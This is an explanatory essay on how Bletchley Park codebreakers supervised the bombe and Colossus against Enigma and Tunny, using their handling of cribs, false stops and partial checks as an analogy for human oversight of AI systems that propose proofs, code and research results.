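# Machine-assisted codebreaking and the human oversight of automated search

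## The ciphers, the machines and the oversight problem

Machine-assisted codebreaking uses machines to search for the settings of a cipher, while people decide what to search for and which results to believe. It grew to an industrial scale during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London where the British Government Code and Cypher School worked on German military messages. A cipher machine could have millions of possible settings, only one of which was right for any given message. The school's machines quickly rejected most of the wrong settings, but some survived by luck and could look much like the right one. Staff then had to find out whether the right setting was among the remaining candidates, the proposed solutions that nobody had yet accepted.

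People who supervise AI systems face a problem like the codebreakers'. The systems produce mathematical proofs, computer programs and research results faster than anyone can check them, and some of them are wrong. The codebreakers left detailed records of how they handled doubtful results from a fast machine, including some of their mistakes. It is unclear how far their methods apply to AI, because a cipher is in several ways an easier problem.

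### Enigma

The German army, air force and navy enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a portable machine with a keyboard and a panel of 26 lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard and then through three rotating wheels to a reflector, which sent it back through the wheels and the plugboard by a different route. The lamp that lit showed the cipher letter. Each key press also moved the right-hand wheel on by one place, and from time to time the wheel next to it moved too, so the same letter typed twice usually came out as two different letters.

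Before starting, an Enigma operator had to set the wheels, rings and plugboard. Army and air force operators chose three wheels from a set of five and placed them in a prescribed sequence, called the wheel order, which allowed 60 arrangements. Naval operators chose from eight wheels and had 336. Each wheel had 26 positions, so three wheels could start in 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, ways. A movable ring on each wheel fixed the point at which the next wheel turned. On the plugboard, ten leads swapped twenty letters in pairs and left the other six unchanged, with about 151 trillion possible pairings. The codebreakers called a letter's plugboard partner its stecker, after the German word for a plug. Even without counting the ring settings, an army Enigma could be set up in roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ ways.

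All the stations on a network used the same printed sheet, which listed the wheels, rings and plugboard pairs for each day. Anyone who recovered this daily key could read the rest of the network's messages for that day with little further work. The design also had a flaw that prevented any letter from being enciphered as itself, because the current always returned by a different route. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain phrase, known as a crib, could therefore rule out any position where a letter in the phrase lined up with the same letter in the cipher text.

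### Tunny

Tunny was Bletchley Park's name for a more advanced system, a cipher attachment that the Lorenz company built for teleprinters. It carried messages between the German high command and army group headquarters. The first radio link opened in June 1941, according to Copeland's *Colossus*, and British codebreakers first read current traffic in July 1942. They knew of 26 links by the time the Allies invaded France in 1944.

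The fullest technical account is *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), the published edition of a secret report that three of the codebreakers compiled in 1945. A teleprinter represents each character as five signals, each of which the codebreakers wrote as a dot or a cross. Tunny added a key letter to each message letter, signal by signal. Two matching signals made a dot, and two different ones made a cross. For example, M (••×××) plus N (••××•) gives T (••••×). Adding N again gives back M, so the receiving machine only had to generate the same key and add it again.

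Twelve wheels produced the key, in three groups.

| Wheels | Positions on each wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Five chi wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | One place after every letter |
| Five psi wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All together or not at all, depending mainly on the motor wheels |
| Two motor wheels | 61, 37 | The first after every letter, the second only when the first showed a cross |

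Each position on a wheel carried a small cam that the Germans could switch on or off, and the sequence of "on" and "off" around the rim was the wheel's pattern. A codebreaker had to find both the patterns and the position of each wheel at the start of a particular message. Good and colleagues put the number of possible patterns for the chi wheels alone at about 10⁴⁵, which the Germans' rules for choosing patterns reduced to about 10³⁸. Once the patterns were known, 22 million combinations of starting positions remained for those five wheels. From August 1944 the Germans changed every pattern daily.

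In November 1942 the mathematician William Tutte found a way to avoid most of this search. He showed that codebreakers could test the first two chi wheels on their own, which left 41 × 31, or 1,271, settings. Because the psi wheels often stood still and repeated a letter, and German military prose was also repetitive, a certain comparison between the cipher text and the wheel patterns would show agreement about 55% of the time at the right setting, in favourable cases, against 50% at a wrong one. The arithmetic was simple, but Max Newman, the mathematician who proposed doing it by machine, once estimated that a single long message might take several hundred years by hand.

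### What the bombe and Colossus did

The bombe was the machine used against Enigma. Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma since 1932 and had built an earlier device, which they described to the British and French in July 1939. Alan Turing designed the British bombe that year. The first arrived in March 1940. A second, with an important improvement by Gordon Welchman, was working by August, and hundreds more eventually followed.

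Staff wired a bombe according to a crib, and its drums then turned through all 17,576 positions of a wheel order. At each position the circuits traced what the crib implied about the plugboard. The drums moved on if this led to a contradiction; otherwise the machine halted, which the codebreakers called a stop. The operator wrote down the position and restarted the machine. An army message could use any of 60 wheel orders, and a bombe could handle at most three at once, so covering them all took at least twenty runs if the crib gave no clue to the wheel order.

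Most stops were false, meaning that a wrong setting had happened not to produce a contradiction. Staff examined each stop by hand, trying to complete the set of plugboard pairs and find the ring positions. They then typed the cipher text into a British machine altered to behave like an Enigma and checked whether German came out. Welchman described the bombe's task as reducing the number of assumptions that needed further analysis to a manageable size.

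Thomas Flowers, a Post Office engineer, designed Colossus to attack Tunny, replacing an earlier machine that compared two loops of paper tape and had trouble keeping them in step. Flowers's diary, which Copeland cites, records its delivery to Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944 and its first job on 5 February. Ten Colossus machines were running when Germany surrendered. Colossus read the cipher text from a single loop at 5,000 characters a second, reproduced the action of the Tunny wheels electronically, and counted the agreements at each setting. At that speed, reading a message of 10,000 letters took two seconds, and trying all 1,271 settings of the first two wheels took about 42 minutes. Later models had five counters working in parallel, which cut the 42 minutes to less than ten. Operators could also set the machine to ignore totals too small to be of interest.

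Colossus produced a list of numbers. Copeland corrects historians who have credited it with more, including one who claimed that it printed English translations. Priestley and Haigh (2019), in *Colossus*, examined its computer architecture and likewise found that it took in streams of signals and put out counts. They concluded that it could not have been useful beyond its own cipher without considerable changes to the hardware. In the process they reconstruct, one section used Colossus to find the positions of the chi wheels, a second machine removed the effect of those wheels from the message, and a different section found the remaining wheels by hand. The message then went through a deciphering machine, and bilingual staff translated the German.

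Good and colleagues describe the middle stage as "a hand job for a cryptographer". It required someone who knew military German well and could add teleprinter letters in his head. In Copeland's example, the codebreaker tries the word *dringend* ("urgent") near the start of the stripped message. Subtracting it leaves a string with obvious runs of repeated letters, which are characteristic of psi wheels standing still. That confirms the guess, and he can try to extend it in either direction.

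This boundary between hand and machine work shifted once enough machines were available. The codebreakers worked out a method for finding all twelve starting positions by machine, provided they already had the wheel patterns. By the end of 1944, with seven Colossi in service, they were using it for a large proportion of the messages they read. People still chose which messages to attack and which counts to run, and decided whether a score was good enough to justify continuing.

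### A shared division of labour

The bombe and Colossus were very different machines, but people organised the work around them the same way. Codebreakers set up the search, the machine rejected most of the settings, and codebreakers judged the rest.

A contradiction on the bombe ruled a setting out completely, as long as the crib was right and the machine was working properly, whereas a low count on Colossus only made a setting unlikely. Either machine could miss the correct setting without warning if the problem was set up wrongly. With a wrong crib, the bombe would normally reject the correct setting. On Colossus, a message could be too short for the correct setting to stand out. Good and colleagues give rough minimum lengths of 1,200 to 6,200 letters, depending on the day's motor pattern, but warn that these figures are very uncertain.

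Errors in the other direction wasted time. If the Colossus section accepted a wrong setting for the chi wheels, skilled linguists could end up working on a text that would never turn into German while other messages waited.

Writers on AI have discussed Bletchley Park before, mostly for other reasons. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit there in November 2023, and Newsday's *The UK's AI summit is taking place at Bletchley Park* reports that the organisers chose the site for its symbolism. Bletchley Park (2023) announced the event as a second moment of history for the site and said representatives of 27 countries would attend. *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* (Laird, 2026) draws lessons from the site's history, arguing that the Allies' advantage came from integrating machines with people and procedures, that rivals adapt to each other continuously, that secrecy needs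 careful management, and that human judgement remains decisive. Laird also notes the division of labour, with people setting the problems and interpreting the results.

These points are reasonable but general. Laird does not discuss how many wrong settings got past the machines, how staff eliminated them, or how strong the evidence had to be before anyone acted on it. More specific comparisons may well exist. The wartime reports are about ciphers, so any lesson for AI at that level of detail is an inference from what the codebreakers did.

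### Oversight, and three kinds of check

"Human oversight" appears in the EU's AI Act and in many other rules for AI, often without a clear meaning. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to define it in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* by distinguishing it from control. They define control as the operational measures people take to prevent failures, either before or while a system runs. Oversight is either a review after the event or a function of management and policy, and is meant to detect failures, correct them or create incentives to avoid them in future. Some oversight is preventive, such as attacking a system before release to find its weak points, but it prevents failures only if people can use some form of control to act on what they find.

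Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human inspector on an automated production line, who can be seen as either an overseer of the line or one of its parts. Similarly, the staff who examined bombe stops oversaw the bombe but were also part of the larger organisation that broke Enigma.

On either description, Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures indispensable. If a system proposes candidates, people must be able to tell wrong ones from right ones in time to act. Having a person in the process does not guarantee that. They describe arrangements in which somebody approves a decision that a computer has effectively already made, which gives only the appearance of oversight. A reviewer who receives far more candidates than he can read may easily end up doing the same.

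How serious the problem is depends on what kind of check is available. Manheim and Homewood discuss changes that language models make to the code of complex systems. Developers can test such a change and can sometimes obtain a formal guarantee about it. Manheim and Homewood think watching the changes as they happen is of little use, because even the people who maintain a system often do not understand what a change will do. This example suggests three cases, which apply to proofs and research results as well as to code.

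In the first case, a quick and exact check exists. A computer can verify a proof in a formal language line by line, however long the proof took to find, and nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever produced it. But the check is exact only for the statement as written. Manheim and Homewood list gaps in the specification as one way formal verification fails, and a program can perfectly satisfy a badly worded requirement. Checking may not always be easier than finding, but it plainly was for Enigma, because a correct key turned a whole message into readable German.

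The second case is a partial check, which catches some errors and misses others. Software tests are partial checks because they try a program on only some of its possible inputs. The stops of the bombe and the scores from Colossus were partial checks too. Most of the codebreakers' ingenuity went into dealing with candidates that had passed some check but could still be wrong, and this is where their experience seems most likely to be useful.

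In the third case the check is a human judgement, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion or whether a change to a program is wise. Manheim and Homewood distinguish errors that reviewers miss because they are fallible, which further review can help catch, from failures that reviewers lack the understanding to recognise, which it cannot. The cryptographer who read stripped Tunny messages by eye also relied on judgement, but he soon learned whether he was right, because a wrong reading would not extend into more German. Someone who misjudges an AI system's research result may wait years for an equally clear answer, or never get one.

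## How people supplied the guesses the machines tested

A bombe could not reject any settings until somebody had guessed part of a message. It tested settings quickly, but only against that guess, known as a crib, and a wrong crib would normally make it reject the correct setting along with the others. Frank Carter, in *From Bombe ‘stops’ to Enigma keys*, warns that short descriptions of the bombe can give the false impression that it did the whole job. Codebreakers often had to make tricky decisions about the crib before they could use the machine.

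### Placing a crib

The codebreaker had to guess both a phrase and where in the message it came. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so he could slide the phrase along the cipher text one place at a time and rule out every position where the same letter lined up in both.

Carter's example is ABSTIMMSPRUQYY, a crib the codebreakers often used. It is the German *Abstimmspruch*, a message for tuning radio sets, with Q replacing *ch* and two Ys at the end. Carter prints 23 letters of cipher text, ISOAOGTPCOGNGZNPMAJMBVY, which gives the 14-letter crib ten starting positions to consider, three of them impossible.

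| Start | Cipher letters opposite ABSTIMMSPRUQYY | Clash |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | AOGTPCOGNGZNPM | A with A, and T with T |
| 8 | PCOGNGZNPMAJMB | P with P |
| 10 | OGNGZNPMAJMBVY | Y with Y |

The other seven positions survive, including the first, which Carter goes on to use. This is roughly what chance would give. A random letter has a 1 in 26 chance of matching, so a wrong position for a 14-letter crib produces no clash about 58% of the time. For a 50-letter crib, this drops to about 14%, which made long cribs much easier to place.

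Sliding the crib could rule out starting points for a phrase but could not confirm one. Testing the seven remaining positions against all 60 wheel orders would have taken a bombe at least 140 runs, so in practice codebreakers had to use what they knew about German messages to choose among the positions.

### Where the guesses came from

A good crib depended on knowing who was writing and what they usually wrote. The 6812th Signal Security Detachment was a US Army unit that ran bombes alongside the British. Its *The US 6812 Bombe Report 1944* (1945) explains that call signs and direction finding showed which service had sent a message and from what area. Many operators had stock phrases. One in North Africa used "Quiet night", one in Czechoslovakia used "Wine barrels on hand", and one in France used "RAF plane over airport".

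Operators could also be careless with the letters they chose themselves. For each message, an army or air force operator picked three letters as a temporary wheel setting and sent them unenciphered. He then picked three more as the starting position for the message, enciphered them at the temporary setting and sent the result. Some operators used runs of letters from the keyboard, and the detachment mentions one who kept using the six letters of his girlfriend's name, Cillie. Codebreakers called such choices "cillies", a word the Americans extended to stock phrases. Anyone who guessed the three hidden letters had three letters of plain text to set against three of cipher text. In his wartime Bletchley Park manual, *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*, Turing (1999) notes that several cillies could replace an ordinary crib.

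In February 1940 John Herivel, a 21-year-old mathematician, thought of another kind of carelessness. At the start of each day, an operator had to turn the ring on every wheel to the position on the key sheet. Herivel guessed that some operators would do this with the wheels already in the machine, leave the wheels roughly where they were, and send the letters showing as the temporary setting for their first message. If operators at several stations did this, their temporary settings would cluster around the day's ring setting.

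The codebreakers plotted these messages on a grid and at first saw no clusters. On 1 May the Germans changed their procedure, and the existing method of breaking Enigma stopped working. Germany invaded the Netherlands and Belgium on 10 May, and the clusters appeared soon afterwards, presumably because operators were tired or in a hurry. By 22 May the codebreakers were reading air force messages again. The Herivel tip, as they called this method, could cut 17,576 possible ring settings to between 6 and 30, few enough to test by hand. Together with cillies, it was their main way into Enigma until the improved bombe took over in August.

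The people who drew up the German key sheets also had a habit of not putting a wheel in the same place two days in a row. Codebreakers who knew one day's wheel order could therefore rule out 28 of the 60 possible orders for the next day. The 6812th Signal Security Detachment had a standard instruction for running the other 32.

Sometimes the Germans sent the same text in two ciphers. The navy, for example, repeated some warnings in a simpler hand cipher for small vessels that did not carry Enigma. Once codebreakers had read the hand version, they had a long, reliable crib for the Enigma version. The sections working on Tunny looked for repeats systematically. Good and colleagues describe a "Cribs Watch" of five German linguists who read messages as they came off the deciphering machines and picked out possible retransmissions. Later, the linguists also marked passages that might serve as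 cribs and filed examples of routine messages.

If no suitable message turned up, the British could provoke one instead of waiting for an operator to repeat himself. The Royal Air Force laid mines at a chosen place, and German naval stations then sent warnings about them. The codebreakers knew the subject and the position in advance, which gave them a crib. They called this "gardening", the air force's code name for laying mines.

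### How a guess could fail

A crib could be correct word for word and still fail. Enigma's middle wheel moved once every 26 letters, at a point that depended on the ring setting. The codebreakers did not know this setting, so they could not make the bombe reproduce the movement, called a turnover. If a turnover fell within the text covered by the menu (the diagram of letter links drawn from the crib), the bombe's drums no longer matched the German wheels, and every stop was false. Carter puts the probability of this at 14/26, or 54%, for a menu spanning 14 letters. A longer crib reduced the number of false stops but made a turnover more likely.

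One remedy was to guess where the turnover came as well. In his treatise, Turing worked through a 25-letter crib, KEINEZUSAETZEZUMVORBERIQT ("no additions to the preliminary report"). He divided it into five stretches, assumed that the turnover fell in one of them, and left out the few letters whose wheel position this made uncertain. Testing all five assumptions took five times as many runs. Testing 25 separate hypotheses would have let him keep every letter, but it would have taken much more machine time.

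Carter quotes an authority who gave a single menu a 30% chance of success at best, and a 60% chance to a pair of menus linked to avoid the turnover problem. These figures are consistent if the guessed words and their position were right about 60% of the time and a turnover spoiled about half of the single menus. On that reading, even experienced codebreakers with a good crib were wrong about the text or its position in about two cases out of five.

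A crib with the wrong words would produce about as many false stops as one with the right words, so the staff could get a normal-looking list of candidates, none of them correct. They would find this out only after working through the stops without getting any German. Even then they might not know whether the wording, the position, the turnover or the wheel order was wrong, or whether they had simply made a mistake. The bombe's output did not show which assumption to change.

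### Working out what Tunny was

The codebreakers knew what kind of machine Enigma was, but when the first Tunny messages arrived in mid-1941, nobody at Bletchley Park had seen the Tunny machine or knew how it worked. So they had no list of settings to search, and a faster codebreaking machine would not have helped.

Some of the earliest evidence came from a German fault on 22 July 1941 that turned the first signal of every character into a dot, so only 16 of the 32 possible characters appeared. These were the 16 that begin with a dot in the standard international teleprinter code, which confirmed that the Germans were using it. Damaged names in the unenciphered openings filled in some details. For example, H/INRICH was clearly HEINRICH, so the unfamiliar symbol "/" had to be the same as E except in its first signal.

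A much bigger mistake followed on 30 August. A German operator typed a message of about 4,000 letters twice and sent both versions with the wheels at the same starting positions. Because Tunny added a key to the message, adding the two cipher texts cancelled the key and left the sum of the two German texts. Identical texts would have cancelled too, but these differed in spacing, misspellings and corrections, and by the end one was more than a hundred letters ahead of the other. Colonel John Tiltman could therefore use what he had read in one version to predict the next letters of the other. He recovered both, and subtracting the German from the cipher text gave 3,976 letters of key.

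The Research Section spent the rest of 1941 trying to work out what sort of machine had produced that key. Good and colleagues blame the lack of progress on the section's wrong assumption that each of the key's five streams of dots and crosses was the sum of two or more patterns, each repeating at a short, fixed interval.

William Tutte, who later devised the statistical attack, received a copy of the key about three months after Tiltman had recovered it. He describes what he did with it in *FISH and I*, a 1998 lecture. Each message began with 12 letters that seemed to give the wheel positions. Eleven of them took 25 different values and the last took only 23, so he multiplied 25 by 23 and wrote out the first stream in rows of 575. He had little faith in the idea but "thought it best to seem busy". Few patterns repeated straight down the columns, but many repeated on a diagonal, shifting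 one place in each row, which meant that the real interval was 574. Tutte then tried 41, a factor of 574, and the repeats became even clearer. The stream turned out to be the sum of two patterns. One had a length of 41 and moved on after every letter. The other had a length of 43 and sometimes stood still, which the section's original hypothesis had not allowed for.

The rest of the Research Section then joined in and split the other four streams the same way. The codebreakers still had to find out what made the pausing wheels stop and start. Ten of the 12 opening letters accounted for ten wheels, which left two letters for the control of the pauses. Five independent controls would have needed at least five letters, so they guessed that a single control moved all five wheels together. To test this, they worked out from each stream a partial record of when its wheel had moved. The five records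 agreed, and the combined record led them to the two motor wheels.

Tutte thought it an exaggeration to say that he had worked all this out alone. He recalled that his colleagues put his part down to "undeserved good luck". But if he had missed the diagonal, he would have tried the same method on the other streams, and the fifth did have a wheel with 23 positions. He also thought the Germans would have got away with the repeated message if their wheel patterns had not contained so many long runs of dots or crosses. In March 1942 the codebreakers recovered about 1,000 letters of newer key, but the earlier method failed on it. They later discovered that the Germans had corrected the patterns.

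### Turing's two cautions

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper whose typeset edition appeared long after his death, Turing (2015) writes that probability is most effective when codebreakers fully understand the type of cipher and only have to find the key. It is less useful for diagnosing the type, although it can help decide between definite rival theories once somebody has suggested them.

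Turing's second caution comes from an example in which three messages in a new kind of traffic all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. A codebreaker wonders whether this is a rule of the cipher. Turing guesses that, before anyone looks at the messages, the chance of such a rule is about one in five million. Random letters would put VG there in all three messages about once in 309 million cases. Together, the two figures give odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule.

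He then points out that the argument is partly fallacious, because it allows only two possibilities, a permanent rule or pure chance. VG might be fixed for that day and change on the next. The rule might allow four pairs, and VG happened to come up three times. Or the cipher might be a simple substitution, with VG standing for a common pair such as TH. The list has no end, so a codebreaker must always remember that there may be "other theories not yet suggested". More evidence of the same kind would not necessarily help, because a fourth message with VG from the same day would support the permanent rule and the one-day rule equally.

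The Research Section was in a similar position in the autumn of 1941. It could have calculated which combination of short, regular patterns best fitted the Tunny key, but even that combination would have been wrong.

### Whether AI can supply the guesses

People supplied the guesses at Bletchley Park because no machine could. AI systems can now propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them, sometimes more efficiently than experts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single processor with a limit of 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four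 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the models were measured against the best human attempt.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. It could match a result in about 17 hours of computing that took the best expert 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the results differed greatly from one problem to another. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert.

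The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. Those with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check. The models' ideas were also fairly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the human submissions either. The key to Tunny was a possibility that the Research Section had left out of its hypothesis, and TasteVal contains no example of comparable originality from models or people.

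People had already chosen the eight problems and written the programs that scored the answers. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, but on four of the problems they did hide the scoring rule, telling the model only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and that of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had known the rule. In almost every run the models built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

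It is harder to say how well AI chooses questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat the papers on research design, but the graders mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable. The human graders did not consistently agree with one another about which questions were good, so this preference is weak evidence of a human advantage.

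Anthropic had the same difficulty in August 2026 when it tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Its best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers. But the researchers' initial scores matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussing the proposals and dropping the less confident scores raised this to 68%.

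In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in the same fields published the following year, instead of relying on graders. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell well short on concrete approaches, which is almost the reverse of what Hall and Myers found. Because this method measures how closely AI proposals resemble what people did next, a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

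On this evidence, people seem unlikely to keep the job of proposing hypotheses once somebody has defined the problem. They may be better at choosing problems, but this is hard to demonstrate when the judges disagree. The case for having people decide what counts as an answer depends less on their skill. At Bletchley Park, the right Enigma key produced readable German, so nobody had to make that decision. Most research does require it, and it depends partly on what people want the answer for. A model can propose its own test, as the models in TasteVal did, but an overseer who accepts both the test and the result may be unable to notice that they rest on the same wrong guess.

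Specifying the answer is also difficult and error-prone for people, as an episode in Turing's treatise shows. An early plan for the bombe needed a way to test all 26 possible plugboard partners of a letter at once. Turing and his colleagues described the electrical problem to engineers and thought they had included just the essentials, but they had given "rather less than the essentials". The eventual solution was mainly mathematical and would not have solved the problem as they had described it. Turing did not blame the engineers, who had found an answer to the problem he gave them and would probably have had it working after a few more months of experiments.

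## How the bombe ruled out settings

The electrical problem Turing took to the engineers arose from the plugboard. The wheels of an army Enigma could start in 60 × 17,576, or about a million, ways, few enough for a machine to try one by one. The plugboard multiplied that number by 151 trillion. Turing found a way to avoid searching through plugboard settings. At each wheel position, he assumed a stecker, or plugboard partner, for a single letter and used the crib to work out what this implied for other letters. If the implications conflicted, the assumption was wrong, and if all 26 possible assumptions failed this way, the wheel position was wrong too.

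The method was to reject wrong settings rather than prove one right. Tony Sale, in *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park*, credits Turing with showing that this was much faster, because a crib could quickly exclude a vast number of wheel positions.

### A contradiction worked out by hand

The 6812th Signal Security Detachment taught the bombe's logic with a crib beginning ANX, the German *an* ("to") followed by an X for a space. The matching cipher text began NLP. The codebreaker picks a wheel order and starting position to test and sets them up on an Enigma with no leads in its plugboard. He then assumes that the plugboard setting being sought connects A to B.

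On the German machine, pressing A would have sent current through the plugboard to B and then into the wheels, so the codebreaker presses B, and lamp X lights. Since the cipher letter was N, the German plugboard must have turned X into N. He does the same with the next two pairs.

| Pair in the crib | Key pressed | Lamp that lights | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A became N | B, the assumed stecker of A | X | N's stecker is X |
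| N became L | X, the stecker of N | Q | L's stecker is Q |
| X became P | N, the stecker of X | L | P's stecker is L |

The second and third conclusions conflict, because L cannot have both Q and P as its partner. So A's stecker is not B at this wheel position. The codebreaker then assumes C, and tries the rest of the alphabet in turn. If every assumption fails, he moves to the next position.

This reduces the plugboard problem from 151 trillion possibilities to 26, but those 26 must be tested at each of 17,576 positions for each of 60 wheel orders. At one minute per assumption, a person working without a break would need about 52 years.

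### Menus and closures

To give this work to a machine, codebreakers first drew the crib as a menu, with a line between each crib letter and the cipher letter opposite it. The crib ABSTIMMSPRUQYY, placed against ISOAOGTPCOGNGZ, produces 14 links, 13 of which form one network. Its main line runs B–S–O–I–A–T–M–G–Y–Z, with branches S–P–C, O–R and G–U. The remaining link, between Q and N, is separate, and Carter leaves it out of the menu in *From Bombe ‘stops’ to Enigma keys*.

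Each link represents the wheels at a known number of steps from the start of the crib. Assuming a stecker for any one letter in the network therefore fixes the steckers of the other 13.

This menu contains no loops. A loop, which the codebreakers called a closure, provides a much stronger test. In the KEINEZUSAETZE crib from Turing's treatise, E stands opposite A at both positions 2 and 5. Whatever E's stecker is, the wheels must turn it into A's stecker at position 2 and back into E's stecker at position 5. If the assumed stecker is wrong, the chance of getting back to the starting letter is only about 1 in 26.

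Turing found five independent loops through E in this crib. He also printed the alphabets that a simplified machine would produce at the correct setting, so readers can follow the eliminations. Ten of the 26 possible steckers for E pass the first loop, far more than usual, because the alphabets for positions 2 and 5 happen to share five pairs of letters. The second loop runs from E to I and back, and leaves only J, L and Y. The third runs from E to A to I and back to E, and leaves only L, which was the correct stecker.

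### Testing 26 assumptions at once

A machine that tried one stecker at a time would have needed 26 passes through the wheel positions. The engineers were trying to avoid these repeated passes electrically.

Turing's own solution was to keep reasoning after a contradiction. Suppose the codebreaker assumes that E's stecker is X, and the first loop implies that it is W. Someone working by hand would stop there, but Turing took W as a new assumption and followed it round the loop too. Every deduction also works in reverse, so any value that can be reached from a false one must be false too. This makes it useful to draw further conclusions from a mistake, although Turing admitted that at first sight doing so "seems quite useless". In his example, the first loop leads from X to W, then to O, F, K, P, S and D, and back to X, which rules out all eight values together. The other loops connect these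 eight to the rest, ruling out every value except L.

Each set of three drums in the bombe reproduced the wheels of an Enigma without its plugboard. Cables of 26 wires, one for each letter, connected the sets in the pattern of the menu. Joining the end of each loop to its beginning fed the conclusions back automatically. The operator put a voltage on one wire to represent an assumed value, and current spread to the wires for every other value that followed from it. Carter's *The Turing Bombe* lists the possible results.

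| Wheel order and position | Assumed stecker | Live wires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Normally 25, with the true stecker left dead |
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Wrong | Any | Normally all 26, occasionally fewer by chance |

If all 26 wires were live, every possible stecker led to a contradiction and the drums moved on. If any wire stayed dead, the machine stopped. The operator's starting assumption did not affect the result, and operators usually chose A.

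According to Sale, the current settled within a few microseconds. Moving the drums and operating the relays took far longer, but a complete run lasted about 18 minutes, or roughly 16 positions a second. The textbook chapter *Bletchley Park and the Bombe* gives 26 × 17,576, or 456,976, as the number of combinations of position and stecker covered in each wheel order.

### What the diagonal board added

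The first bombe relied entirely on loops to spread the current, and Carter explains that it needed at least three of them to work properly. Jonah Weinbaum simulated the machine with fewer loops in *Action This Day*, a master's thesis at Dartmouth College. With a single loop that had an even number of links, the machine stopped at all 17,576 positions, because the wheels always swap the letters in 13 pairs and an even number of such swaps in a row can never connect all 26 wires in one circuit. With an odd number of links, it still stopped at about 16,200 positions.

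Few intercepted messages yielded a crib with three loops. Sale describes the early results as not very encouraging, since most menus had too few loops and the bombe made many incorrect stops.

Gordon Welchman's improvement used the fact that a plugboard lead works in both directions, so if N's stecker is X, then X's stecker is N. His diagonal board had 26 × 26 terminals, with a row for each letter and a column for each possible stecker. A permanent wire joined the terminal for "N has stecker X" to the terminal for "X has stecker N", and likewise for every other pair.

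In the third step of the hand solution, the codebreaker took his deduction that N's stecker was X and used it in reverse to find what the wheels did to X. Nothing in those three pairs links N to X, so the first bombe could not have made that step. The diagonal board made the step possible, and it let current reach parts of the menu that the crib had left unconnected.

Joan Murray, a mathematician who worked on the bombe, recalled that Welchman had been trying to use menus in two or more separate pieces, which is apparently why he wanted the diagonal board. She also recalled that Turing soon realised the board would solve the problem of testing 26 assumptions at once. The second bombe could work with one closure, and sometimes with none if the menu had enough letters.

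With a standard plugboard, the extra wires could not make the machine miss the correct setting, because at that setting the wire for the true plugboard pairing, or stecker, only joined two points that already belonged to the correct solution. The Enigma Uhr, an attachment the German air force began using in 1944, threatened this guarantee. In most of its positions, the plugboard could turn one letter into another without turning the second back into the first.

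Codebreakers also wired in some less safe constraints, based on German habits. Some of the people who drew up key sheets never paired neighbouring letters of the alphabet. The 6812th Signal Security Detachment had a special plug that made the bombe reject any setting with such a pair. Turing suggested a similar connection for networks where letters without a partner one day always had one the next. These rules greatly reduced the number of stops, but if the Germans broke one, the bombe would discard the correct setting without warning. Turing also mentions plans for a "majority vote" device, which would reject a setting only if it contradicted, say, three separate pieces of doubtful data.

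### What a stop meant

The bombe stopped when its circuits failed to rule out a setting, and this was the only evidence it gave for that setting. Turing described the stecker shown at a stop as possibly correct, then stated this more exactly: "if this Stecker is not correct the position is not correct". Staff therefore had only one stecker value to consider at that position, and the position itself could easily be wrong.

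Some stops contained contradictions. Turing gives an example in which the machine stopped with R as the stecker of E. This implied that L was the stecker of both Z and W, which is impossible. But L did not appear in the crib, so no circuit connected the two deductions and the machine could not detect the conflict. Staff had to find such contradictions by hand afterwards.

Most false stops happened by chance, not because of faults in the machine. A wrong setting scrambles letters more or less at random, so among nearly half a million combinations, some will satisfy the menu.

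### Predicting the number of stops

Because false stops were a matter of chance, Turing could calculate roughly how many a menu would produce. For a menu in one connected piece with *c* closures, his formula for each wheel order was:

expected stops = 26⁴⁻ᶜ × *H*

With no closures, the first term is 26⁴, or 456,976, the number of combinations of position and stecker. Each closure divides this by 26. Removing one link from each loop leaves a network that still joins all the letters, so an assumption about one letter fixes the steckers of all the others. Each link put back adds the condition that the wheels at that position turn one of these steckers into another. At a wrong setting, this happens by chance about one time in 26.

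*H* is the share of combinations that survive the diagonal board. It falls as the menu gains letters, because each new letter is another possible partner for the rest, and every partnership has to hold in both directions. *H* is 0.92 for a menu of two letters, 0.087 for eight, and 0.000095 for 14. Turing called the method of calculating these figures "very tedious and uninteresting" and did not describe it.

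| Letters on the menu | No closures | 1 closure | 2 closures | 3 closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 58 | 2.2 |
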